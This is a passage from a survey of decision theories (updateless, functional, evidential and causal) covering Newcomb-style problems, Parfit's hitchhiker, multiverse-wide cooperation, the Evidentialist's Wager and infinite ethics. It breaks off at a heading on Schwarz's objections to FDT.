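Under Dai's original rule, an agent chose an output for the input it had received. He later found cases where this seemed to fail. Suppose that two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and that they win a prize only if one presses button A and the other presses button B. The copy in room 1 can't choose well without some idea of what it would do in room 2. Knowing that both rooms contain the same algorithm isn't enough, because the two choices are outputs for different inputs.

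The remedy is to choose among complete policies. There are four ways to assign a button to each room number, and two of them win. If both copies use the same method to pick one of the winning policies, they press different buttons. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule exactly. For every mapping *f* from possible inputs to outputs, the algorithm calculates

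EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*), summed over all combinations of histories *E*

Here M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to *E* if the algorithm implements *f*. The algorithm finds the best mapping, *f*\*, before it considers any input. When input X arrives, it returns *f*\*(X).

This answers the difficulty raised earlier, that agents who observe different things run different computations and needn't act alike. The search for *f*\* takes no observations as input, so agents with the same values and prior beliefs all arrive at the same mapping. Each agent then applies that mapping to what it observes, so they share a policy even if no two of them do the same thing.

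Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example in which an agent loses money by deciding only after it observes its situation. A researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the program can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is confident that the program would pay. If the program is a causal agent, it will pay once the virus is released, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program instead compares "always pay" with "never pay" before it observes anything, it picks "never pay", and the researcher does not release the virus.

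Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only help. The policy "do whatever is best given what you have seen" is always one of the options, so an agent that chooses among policies can imitate one that updates, but not vice versa. But their argument assumes that the agent should judge policies from its standpoint before the observation, and a causal theorist facing a live virus has no obvious reason to accept that.

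### Paying the driver

Yudkowsky and Soares add figures to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He can't enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Once she is safely in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent also refuses, because she already knows that she is safe and it would be bad news to learn that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the expected results are

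- an agent who would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- an agent who would refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares defend paying by comparing it with precommitment. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to pay if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had done so.

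Soares has since rejected the suggestion that he pays because of a commitment. When he imagines refusing to pay at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert, because his counterfactuals include the driver's response. He therefore pays without having bound himself to anything. He regards talk of commitments as a way to explain the choice to people who evaluate counterfactuals differently. His not needing a commitment matters for a multiverse because agents in separate worlds never met to commit to a common plan, so they would have no commitment to keep if correlated choice required one.

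Causal theorists can resist this argument by rejecting what Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls Dynamic Consistency, the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. For a causal agent, paying the driver is rational to plan but not to carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, consider such mismatches rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory that advises agents to stop using it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

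Intuition is not much help here. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The Predictor fills box B only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. In both cases, an agent gets something worth a million dollars only if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes, perhaps because they feel they owe something to a person who saved their life and feel no such debt in Newcomb's problem.

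### Why a determined choice is still a choice

Yudkowsky accepts that the output of a computation is fixed, but he denies that this takes control away from the agent.

The argument in *Timeless Control* (2008) depends on separating control from change. Suppose a lamp is off at 7:00, someone flips the switch at 7:01, and the lamp is on at 7:02. She has changed the lamp between 7:00 and 7:02, but she hasn't changed its state at 7:02, because it was never off at 7:02. Nobody could change a single moment unless there were a second kind of time in which that moment was first one way and then another. If control required changing a moment, even an undetermined will wouldn't have it. People can still determine how a moment turns out, even when physics determines their decisions.

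Yudkowsky argues that a fixed future can contain free choices because a fixed past can. Suppose somebody rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30. By 7:30 the rescue is in the past and can't be changed, but nobody would conclude that the rescuer had no choice or deserves no credit.

His 2010 paper describes a world that would leave no room for choice. An alien author writes a novel about the Second World War and forces living people to re-enact it. If Hitler refuses his part, hidden machinery alters him or gives some other German the same ambitions. The war happens whatever anybody decides. In an ordinary deterministic world the outcome is just as fixed, but people's decisions help determine it, so different decisions would lead to a different outcome.

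This removes one objection to the argument but gives little support to the logical view in particular. Switches and rescues work by ordinary causes, so a causal theorist can accept everything in *Timeless Control*. Yudkowsky also admits that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and that such counterfactuals are properties of a causal diagram, not facts anyone could find in the world. To extend an agent's control to distant worlds, he still needs the extra node for the output of a computation.

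### A thousand worlds

Suppose that 1,000 equally weighted worlds each contain agents with the same values and the same procedure, who all want some project to succeed. Whatever they do, the project will succeed in 300 worlds and fail in 600. In the other 100, it will succeed only if they make an effort. No agent can tell which kind of world it is in.

The worlds needn't contain the same people. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires several instances of the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. The agents in these worlds could likewise differ in memory, language and temperament, as long as they decide about effort in the same way.

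The agents all have the same information, so either all of them make the effort or none do. If they all do, 400 worlds succeed instead of 300, which raises the success rate from 30 to 40 per cent. In 900 worlds the effort makes no difference, just as the people in the alien author's world make no difference to the war. In the other 100, the outcome is equally determined, but it depends on what the agents do.

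Whether they make the effort depends on what they want and what they believe. Say that success is worth 100 to them and the effort costs 5. If they correctly believe that one world in ten depends on effort, trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so they try. Changing one thing at a time gives different results:

| Change to the example | Value of trying, as the agents see it | Do they try? | Worlds that succeed |
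|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes | 40% |
| Success is worth only 20 to them | −3 | No | 30% |
| They believe that only 1 world in 100 depends on effort | −4 | No | 30% |
| Only 10 worlds depend on effort, and 690 fail regardless, but they still believe that 100 do | 5 | Yes | 31% |

Values matter, since agents who care less about the project stop trying and succeed less often. But the agents' values alone don't determine the figure of 40 per cent, which also depends on their beliefs, their procedure and the spread of worlds. The numbers 300 and 600 are assumptions, so they don't show how much of any real outcome is beyond an agent's influence.

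A success rate doesn't settle what happens in any one world, either. An agent who makes the effort should expect success with a probability of 40 per cent. If its world does succeed, the chance that the effort made the difference is only 100 in 400, or 25 per cent, because the other 300 successes would have happened anyway. Among agents who didn't try and saw their project fail, one in seven would have succeeded by trying. None of them could tell from the result which one they were. (Who should get credit for the extra 100 worlds is a further question again.)

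The example so far doesn't depend on the logical view. In the 100 worlds that respond to effort, the effort causes the success. A causal agent who believes it has a one-in-ten chance of living in such a world would try for the same reason as anyone else, and the total would still be 400. It would just regard the extra successes as a hundred separate achievements.

### The same values with different procedures

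The procedures lead to different choices when a predictor is involved. Suppose that in the 100 sensitive worlds the effort itself has no effect. Instead, a perfect predictor has already helped the project if and only if it expected the agents to make the effort. Everything else is as before, and all the agents know how the predictor works.

A causal agent now sees that its effort can't cause success in any of the 1,000 worlds. It expects to lose 5 by trying, so it doesn't try. The predictor foresees this and gives no help, and causal agents succeed in 30 per cent of worlds. An FDT agent imagines its decision function returning "try" and the predictor responding, so it puts the value of trying at 5. It tries, and FDT agents succeed in 40 per cent of worlds. Evidential agents also try, because trying is evidence that the help has come, and they succeed at the same rate. But if agents see the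 help arrive before they have to make the effort, as the hitchhiker sees that she has reached the city, evidential agents don't try. The predictor foresees this too, and their success rate drops to 30 per cent.

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that evidential and causal agents would each take both boxes if they saw that box B was full, so they almost always find it empty and leave with $1,000. An FDT agent would take only box B, so it almost always finds $1 million there. As in the original Newcomb game, the difference in winnings comes from how the agents decide, not from what they want.

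Soares and Fallenstein find the same thing within a single agent. In their example, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it can rewrite its own code before it is copied, it will make itself a cooperator, because the copy will then be one too, and each will get a payoff of 2. If it can rewrite its code only after it is copied, it will leave the code as it is, because it can no longer affect the copy. Both will then defect and get 1 each. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences determine the best act only when combined with a way of evaluating counterfactuals, and they call the combination an "optimization target".

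An agent's values would determine its decision procedure if intelligent agents noticed and repaired procedures that served them badly, because agents with the same values would then end up deciding alike. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this won't happen by default. In their counterexample, a variant of the blackmail case, the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Rewriting itself to never pay would protect the agent, because the researcher would foresee that change too.

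A causal agent doesn't make this repair. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, which nothing it does now can affect. If the researcher has forecast that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and refusing would lose it $150 million while paying would lose it $100 million. Depending on how it draws its causal graph, it might even pay $49 million to avoid being repaired. An agent that treats the old code as another instance of its own procedure accepts the repair, so the demand never arrives.

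## The evidential view: a choice as news about similar agents elsewhere

An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents. If it cooperates, it learns that a reasoner of its kind cooperates in this kind of situation, so it should expect similar reasoners to cooperate too. This inference requires only conditional probabilities, not a node for the output of a computation or an account of what would follow from an output the computation never returns.

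Oesterheld introduces the idea with a game he adapts from Hofstadter. An organiser writes to 20 people and tells them that they think alike about strange problems such as this one. Each must reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives every other player $2, and replying D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own money.

Each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. But D is worth $5 more than C whatever the others do, so a causal agent defects. An evidential agent expects *a* of the other 19 players to cooperate if she cooperates, and *b* if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* dollars and defecting is worth 2*b* + 5, so she cooperates if *a* − *b* is more than 2.5. For that, each of the others has to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, which is far less than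 perfect correlation.

A player's choice stops being useful evidence once she has better evidence about what the others will choose. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker with an almost flawless record of predicting these games reads a player's postcard and tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. *a* and *b* are then nearly equal, so she does better to change her C to a D. Most of the players defect because the postal worker has been telling all of them such things. Agents in separate regions of a multiverse can't observe one another's choices, so they don't face this problem. An updateless agent would avoid it anyway by settling on cooperation before hearing the prediction.

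One objection is that the player only improves her forecast of what the others do and changes nothing. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that nobody changes what was going to happen, even by flipping a light switch. Yudkowsky gave a similar reply in *Timeless Control*. A causal theorist can accept this and still object that there is no causal link between one player's postcard and another's.

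### Why agents with different values might help one another

Oesterheld's argument of 2017 moves the game to a multiverse. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A large universe or multiverse contains many agents who reason about decisions much as we do.
2. If one of them decides to help agents with other values, this is evidence that the others decide likewise.
3. These agents want many different things, because a way of deciding doesn't determine what an agent values.
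4. Some of them care about what happens in distant regions and can work out roughly what the others value.
5. Each sometimes has a chance to do a lot for other values at little cost to its own.
6. An agent that takes such chances should expect more agents elsewhere to further its own values, and this can be worth more than what it gives up.

He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with broader values. In another world, an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to add to them, but she is surrounded by suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, either one's choice to help is evidence that the other will help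 too.

The argument depends on step 3, since agents who all wanted the same thing would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld defends it by pointing out that decision theories are about achieving goals, whatever the goals are. If 20 sadists played the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars, they would have the same reason to cooperate. He also observes that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik have very different values, even though they agree that non-causal considerations matter for decisions.

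Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who tries to exploit the correlation and get everyone to help him by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't share his reason for exempting Dennis, so his choice suggests that they are each exempting themselves.

Oesterheld also gives a simple condition for when helping pays. Suppose that *n* perfectly correlated agents all have unrelated values. Each can produce *b*<sub>u</sub> units for its own values or *b*<sub>other</sub> units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If all of them look after themselves, each gets *b*<sub>u</sub>. If they all help, any given agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the beneficiaries of each decision, so it expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*<sub>other</sub>, and helping is better if

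*k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>u</sub>

The number of agents cancels out, because *n* agents give *n* times as much help but share it among *n* sets of values. This complicates another of Oesterheld's claims, that large numbers compensate for weak correlation. If one agent's decision to cooperate makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, that agent should expect 10 million more cooperators. But how much they help its values depends on how many sets of values there are. With 1,000 equally common sets, about 10,000 of the extra cooperators would help the agent's values, and about 10,000 others would share those values and give up *b*<sub>u</sub> each. Cooperation is then worthwhile if 10,000 × (*b*<sub>other</sub> − *b*<sub>u</sub>) is more than *b*<sub>u</sub>, so almost any gain from trade is enough. If each of the billion agents had its own values,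 *b*<sub>other</sub> would have to be more than 100 times *b*<sub>u</sub>.

On the evidential view, cooperation doesn't require the beneficiary to repay the favour. Oesterheld describes a long list of players who don't know their places on it. Each can add $5 to the next player's payoff or take $2 for herself. The next player can never repay her, but the previous player is in almost the same position and will probably make the same choice, so a player who gives should expect to receive $5. If the players know their places, the first knows that nobody can give to her, so she takes the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, as does each later player in turn, unless the players are updateless.

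This changes the claim that success across worlds follows from an agent's values. If Oesterheld is right, how well a set of values does depends partly on agents who don't hold those values but decide in a similar way. The agents who succeed or fail together are those who share a decision procedure, even if they want very different things.

Oesterheld advises all cooperators to pursue the same impartially weighted sum of their values, because agents who favour their own values would miss some gains from trade. CLR recommends that agents work on whatever they have a comparative advantage in and start with the values found on Earth, since nobody can observe values held elsewhere.

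### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) argue that even an altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right should usually act as an evidential agent would, provided she gives EDT some credence.

Their example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. CDT favours taking both boxes because doing so saves one more life, whatever box B contains. On EDT, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8.

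Suppose she has 99 per cent credence in CDT and 1 per cent in EDT, and weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it. Taking both boxes wins by 0.99 to 0.088. But many people and aliens elsewhere may face similar problems and think about them in similar ways. Her taking one box would then be evidence that they save more lives too. This raises the stakes on EDT but not on CDT, because she has no causal influence on the others. Taking one box wins once the stakes on EDT are more than 11.25 times what they were. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that about 1,025 other agents would be enough, even if her taking one box raised the probability that each of them does the same by only one percentage point.

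A case with rounder numbers separates the wager from the boxes. An altruist has 10 per cent credence in EDT. One option is better by 1 unit on CDT, and the other is better on EDT by 0.5 units for each correlated agent, counting herself. With *n* such agents, the two sides are

- for the first option: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- for the second option: 0.1 × 0.5 × *n* = 0.05*n*

The two options are equal at 18 agents, and the second wins above that. If her credence in EDT were only 1 per cent, the second option would win only above 198. She has to be altruistic because a selfish agent gains nothing when strangers in other galaxies do well, so its stakes would not grow with their number.

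The wager also depends on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which box A is certainly empty and box B holds $1 million or nothing. On CDT the choice makes no difference, while EDT strongly favours taking only box B, so even someone with 90 per cent credence in CDT seems to have good reason to take only box B. They also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. With lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it, yet each theory, taken alone, implies that the agent should save the $5 and act as it already recommends.

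They admit that the wager faces a serious regress problem. Someone unsure between CDT and EDT should presumably also be unsure how to choose under that uncertainty, then unsure how to settle that, and so on. One rival to hedging is to follow the theory one finds most probable, which would block the wager. They assume that the regress has some solution, and conclude only that if people should hedge, they should mostly side with EDT.

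### Comparing stakes between theories

The calculation measures value under CDT and EDT on the same scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because the two theories use different probabilities but the same values for outcomes. An altruist who thinks saving ten lives is ten times as good as saving one can use that judgment with either theory.

They consider the objection that this "stacks the deck" for EDT. A similar problem arises between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. Suppose we set the scale so that the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world with a million people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare is then worth a million times as much on the total view as on the average view. Anyone who hedged between the theories would almost always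 follow the total view, and some philosophers think this is a good reason to reject the scale.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that their own scale can favour CDT. In their counterexample, box A holds $10,000 for a good charity, and box B holds $20,000 or nothing. The agent has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, faces sums half as large, and gives the money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The stakes on CDT are $10,000 with or without the twin. On EDT, taking only box B would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's choice cancels half of that and leaves $4,800.

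The counterexample shows that EDT doesn't win by definition. It is less reassuring about actual decisions, because MacAskill and colleagues also argue that such cases are rare when there are many correlated agents. For an altruist who accepts their picture of the world, EDT still nearly always wins. Their stronger defence is that the theories share a value function, so if a life in a distant galaxy matters to her, it matters whichever theory she uses to choose.

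They also assume that agents who tend to choose as she does outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. If the second group were larger, EDT would advise her to take both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT.

### When more agents change the ranking

A large world may seem to leave most decisions unchanged. Suppose that an altruist is certain of EDT and can do either 3 units of good or 2. If 1,000 agents, including her, will all make the same choice, the options are worth 3,000 and 2,000. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, so she would choose the same option if she ignored the other agents.

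This objection is right about many ordinary choices. It doesn't defeat the wager, where the number of agents multiplies the stakes on one theory but not the other. It also fails in several cases where the agent has no doubts about EDT.

Trade between agents with different values is the clearest case in which an agent can't calculate her total gain by multiplying her local result. A suffering reducer gains nothing for her own values by helping to build a happy, artistic society, and multiplying that by 1,000 still gives nothing. Yet she may have good reason to help, because her doing so is evidence that agents with other values are relieving suffering where they live. Her gain comes from their actions, which differ from hers.

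Thresholds can reverse a ranking too. Oesterheld mentions someone who wants the multiverse to contain at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and doesn't care about further proofs. Suppose a proof is worth 150 units to her, and each attempt subtracts 1 unit and has a 1 per cent chance of success. If she is the only one who could try, trying has an expected value of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If 1,000 correlated agents all try, they almost certainly find a proof, but together they lose 1,000 units to gain 150. They would do better if each tried with a probability of about 4 per cent. Around 40 would then try, with a one-in-three chance of at least one proof and an expected net gain of about 9 units.

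Correlated agents can also do better if something distinguishes them. In another of Oesterheld's games, 20 players succeed only if exactly five of them send in a letter. If each sends one with a probability of one quarter, they succeed about 20 per cent of the time. If each player is given a different number from 1 to 20, they can all adopt the policy that only players numbered 1 to 5 send a letter, and succeed every time. They could not find this policy by multiplying a single player's result.

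Risk aversion is another exception. Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,500. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, but a cautious agent acting alone might refuse it. If a million correlated agents gamble independently, about 1,000 succeed, saving about 1.5 million lives. A million cautious agents would save one million, so the gamblers would do worse only if fewer than 667 succeeded, which is practically impossible. So a cautious agent who cares about the total should gamble. Oesterheld compares such cases to a box of a million balls, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, though nobody knows which ones they are.

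Spreading the risk across agents depends on their outcomes being independent. If the gamble is on a drug that works either everywhere or nowhere, because chemistry is the same in all these worlds, a million agents who take the gamble will all succeed or all fail. There is still a 99.9 per cent chance that they save nobody, so the cautious agent has the same reason to refuse as before. Nor can the agents spread the risk that the argument itself is wrong because there are no correlated agents.

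Finally, different options may involve different numbers of agents. Suppose that 10,000 correlated agents can each fund a clinic, which does 1 unit of good, and that 1,000 of them can repair a dam instead, which does 2. An agent with both options would choose the dam if she considered only her own world. But suppose that choosing the clinic is evidence that all 10,000 agents fund one, while choosing the dam is evidence that the 1,000 agents with dams repair them and the other 9,000 do nothing. Then the clinic option yields 10,000 units and the dam option 2,000. If the other 9,000 would fund their clinics anyway, the comparison includes only the agents with dams, who do 2,000 units of good by repairing them and 1,000 by funding clinics. As Oesterheld says, acting for a particular reason gives an agent no evidence about others who don't share that reason.

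### Weighing worlds and infinitely many copies

The calculations so far take the number of agents as given. An altruist might think it equally likely that she is alone or that 1,000 agents elsewhere choose as she does. Her choice matters far more if the others exist, so she should mostly do what would be best in that case. Oesterheld accepts this as a practical reason to act as though the universe were large. He adds that it depends on one's values, since someone who cares about average welfare may have more influence in a small universe and should give more weight to that possibility.

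An infinite universe is harder to handle. If infinitely many copies of the agent each save ten lives, the total is infinite, and it would be the same if each saved only one. Standard arithmetic therefore gives an evidential altruist no reason to take one box. CLR discusses the general problem, called infinitarian paralysis, in which the world already contains infinite value and so every act seems equally good. It argues that this is not a special objection to multiverse-wide cooperation, because it would also defeat any other ethical theory that adds up value across the world. That is fair, but the problem still needs a solution.

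MacAskill and colleagues use a principle from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which compares worlds over larger and larger regions around the agent. If one world contains more value than another in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better world. In a region with 50 copies of the agent, taking one box saves 500 lives and taking both saves 50, and the gap widens as the region grows. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius extended the principle to uncertain acts by comparing expected value in each region. Under his version, the stakes on EDT grow without limit while those on CDT stay fixed, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager once the region is large enough.

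A drawback of the principle is that it can rank one infinite world above another when the two differ only in who lives near the agent. This conflicts with Pareto, the plausible rule that two worlds are equally good if the same people exist in both and each person is equally well off in both. MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's finding that Pareto, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to compare. They therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability.

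Recent essays disagree about how serious the difficulties of infinite ethics are. In *On infinite ethics* (2022), Joe Carlsmith says the hard problem is how to value infinite outcomes, and especially gambles over them. He finds that existing proposals tend to give no guidance on many choices or to conflict with attractive principles. Schmied had shared Carlsmith's worry, but reports in *A personal update on infinite ethics* that he became more optimistic after reading *Evaluating the infinite* by the philosopher Toby Ord.

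Ord uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite numbers that behave more like finite ones. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) gives the example that infinitely many twos add up to twice as much as infinitely many ones. One way to get this result is to keep the whole sequence of running totals. The totals for the twos (2, 4, 6 and so on) are always double those for the ones (1, 2, 3 and so on). By the same method, a world where every copy saves ten lives is ten times as good as a world where every copy saves one.

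According to Marginal Revolution, defining some hyperreals requires choosing an ultrafilter, and nothing determines which to choose. An ultrafilter is a rule for deciding which sets of positions in a sequence count as nearly all of them. Suppose worlds alternately gain one unit and lose one, so that the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The sum is 1 if the odd positions count as nearly all, and 0 if the even ones do. The choice doesn't affect the comparison between ten lives and one, because the first sequence is ahead at every position. It matters in closer cases, such as a universe where correlated agents and agents who do the opposite keep overtaking each other in number.

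If a policy succeeds in infinitely many worlds and fails in infinitely many, its success rate also depends on the order in which the worlds are listed. Listing one failure after each success gives a rate of one half. Listing two failures after each success gives one third, even though both lists contain every world exactly once. Giving each world the same weight doesn't solve this, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

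Quantum branches avoid this problem because their weights add up to 1. In an infinite space, one could measure the proportion of successes within larger and larger spheres. If the universe looks much the same everywhere on the largest scales, this proportion should settle at a single value wherever the spheres are centred. But Tegmark's Level IV, where every mathematical structure exists, has no distances between worlds, so spheres can't be defined there. One proposal is to give more weight to worlds with simpler laws, though it isn't obvious why success in a simple world should count for more. Oesterheld raises a further difficulty for views on which every possible world is real. On these views, everything that can happen happens somewhere, whatever anyone does, so no act seems better than any other.

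## The causal view: an agent answers for what it brings about

Infinite totals are less of a problem for a causal agent than for an evidential one, because her acts affect only a limited region. She can compare what each option would bring about there and ignore everything else. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) think this is the right comparison in a finite universe too. On their view, an agent may hope that similar agents elsewhere do well, but she has no reason to choose as if she were choosing for them.

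### Taking the thousand dollars

Greene discusses the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, which has no boxes. On a Monday, a rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. He is very good at predicting her choices, and he predicted this one the previous Friday. He deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept it.

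The dominance argument for accepting runs as follows:

1. Either the million is in her account or it isn't.
2. If it is, accepting leaves her with $1,001,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000.
3. If it isn't, accepting leaves her with $1,000 and refusing leaves her with nothing.
4. Nothing she does on Monday can affect what he paid in on Friday.
5. So she should accept.

She doesn't need to know how accurate the psychologist is. A friend who could see her balance would advise her to accept, whatever the balance was.

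Step 4 is essential. A student might reason similarly that she will either pass an exam or fail it, and in either case she would rather not have studied. Her reasoning is bad because studying affects whether she passes. The woman's choice doesn't affect her balance, but it is evidence of what her balance is, so an evidential theorist can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

The argument counts more strongly against EDT if the psychologist tells the woman her balance before she decides. As in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent then accepts the bill whatever he tells her. So if he says nothing, she refuses the bill even though she knows she would want it once she learned her balance. This violates a principle Greene cites from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that an agent should choose an option now if she can infer that she would think it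 best with full information. A causal agent satisfies the principle by accepting the bill in both versions, while an FDT agent refuses it in both.

### Why causal agents end up poor

People who refuse the bill usually have a million dollars, and people who accept it, as causal agents do, usually have a thousand. This raises the question of why causal agents usually end up with less money if they choose rationally.

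The philosopher David Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor richly rewards people who are predicted to choose irrationally. On Monday, the woman may well wish that she had been the sort of person who refuses when the psychologist made his prediction on Friday. She can still refuse, but she can no longer choose what she was like then.

Lewis also considers whether a predictor could leave evidential agents poor in the same way, by promising a million to anyone he expects to choose irrationally by their standards. He argues that this is impossible, because once the predictor has convincingly announced which choice he rewards, making that choice is good news and therefore rational by evidential standards.

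Evidential agents do lose in other games. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which they predictably do worse than causal agents. He argues that for almost any two theories, there is a case where one does better on average than the other.

Schwarz objects that such comparisons are relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which causal theorists order from a five-star menu and evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence that they choose better. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Most people who refuse the psychologist's bill get $1,000,000 when the alternative was $1,001,000, while most who accept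 it get $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

In the dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica takes one box and Chloe takes both. Erica treats long-run wealth as evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe replies that the people Erica is comparing had different opportunities. This brings back the original disagreement, because whether two players face the same choice depends on whether the contents of the box count as part of the choice. Someone who looks only at what the players know will say they face the same choice.

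Even if the comparison is unfair to causal agents, Greene argues, they shouldn't say the psychologist rewards people for being irrational. The psychologist pays people he predicts will refuse, and the claim that refusing is irrational needs a separate argument. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* instead describes a demon who punishes rationality itself, scanning people's brains and torturing anyone who reaches a minimum level of it. Greene thinks that if causal theorists are right about what rationality requires, they should accept that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem.

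### Greene's experiments

Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist who tests drugs. The scientist varies the treatment, holds other factors fixed and measures the effect. A decision theorist can run the same kind of test as a thought experiment, because the description of the problem determines the results. But she must first decide whether to vary the act or the decision theory that people use.

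An experimenter who varies the act holds the bank balance fixed, and finds that accepting always leaves people $1,000 richer than refusing would have. If she instead varies the decision theory and lets the psychologist predict each group accurately, she finds that theories recommending refusal produce millionaires. Greene attributes much of the dispute to this difference in what is varied, which arises even if everyone calculates expected value causally. Another experimenter might measure only the correlation between acts and outcomes, as an evidential theorist would.

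| What the experimenter studies | Balance unknown | Balance known | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects of the act | Accept | Accept | Smoke |
| Correlation between act and outcome | Refuse | Accept | Refrain, though some evidential theorists disagree |
| Causal effects of using a decision theory | Refuse | Refuse | Smoke |

This is why evidential agents' success doesn't generalise. They get rich if the psychologist keeps quiet about the balance and stay poor if he reveals it. In the smoking lesion, they give up the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. Greene calls theories that aim to do well in all three cases "success-first".

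He examines three earlier attempts. David Gauthier recommends carrying out a plan if following it would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Before Friday the best plan is to refuse the bill, and after Friday the best plan is to accept it, but Gauthier doesn't specify which time counts. Edward McClennen recommends keeping one's earlier resolutions, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the psychologist on Monday. Christopher Meacham recommends the strategy that an agent would have bound herself to before she had any evidence.

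Meacham's agent doesn't know whether the prediction has been made yet. If the probability that it hasn't is *p* and the predictor is nearly perfect, binding herself to refuse gains her $999,000 × *p* and costs her $1,000 × (1 − *p*), so it pays only if *p* is above 0.001. Greene sees no good way to determine *p*, but he suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on time.

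Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he sets aside unfair cases, in which somebody punishes people for the decision theory they hold. He compares these cases to a drug trial in which somebody poisons every patient who receives the drug. Even with them excluded, he suspects that no decision theory does best in every problem.

If the psychologist made his prediction before the woman was born, no decision theory she adopts could have influenced it. To change the prediction, an experimenter would have to vary whatever produced her, which Greene calls an "agent generator", and that wouldn't test her rationality. She can't influence agents in other worlds either. If the experimenter changed her decision theory and nobody else's, the results would differ only in her own world. To change the success rate across the multiverse, he would have to change what produces such agents in every world.

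### Schwarz's objections to FDT

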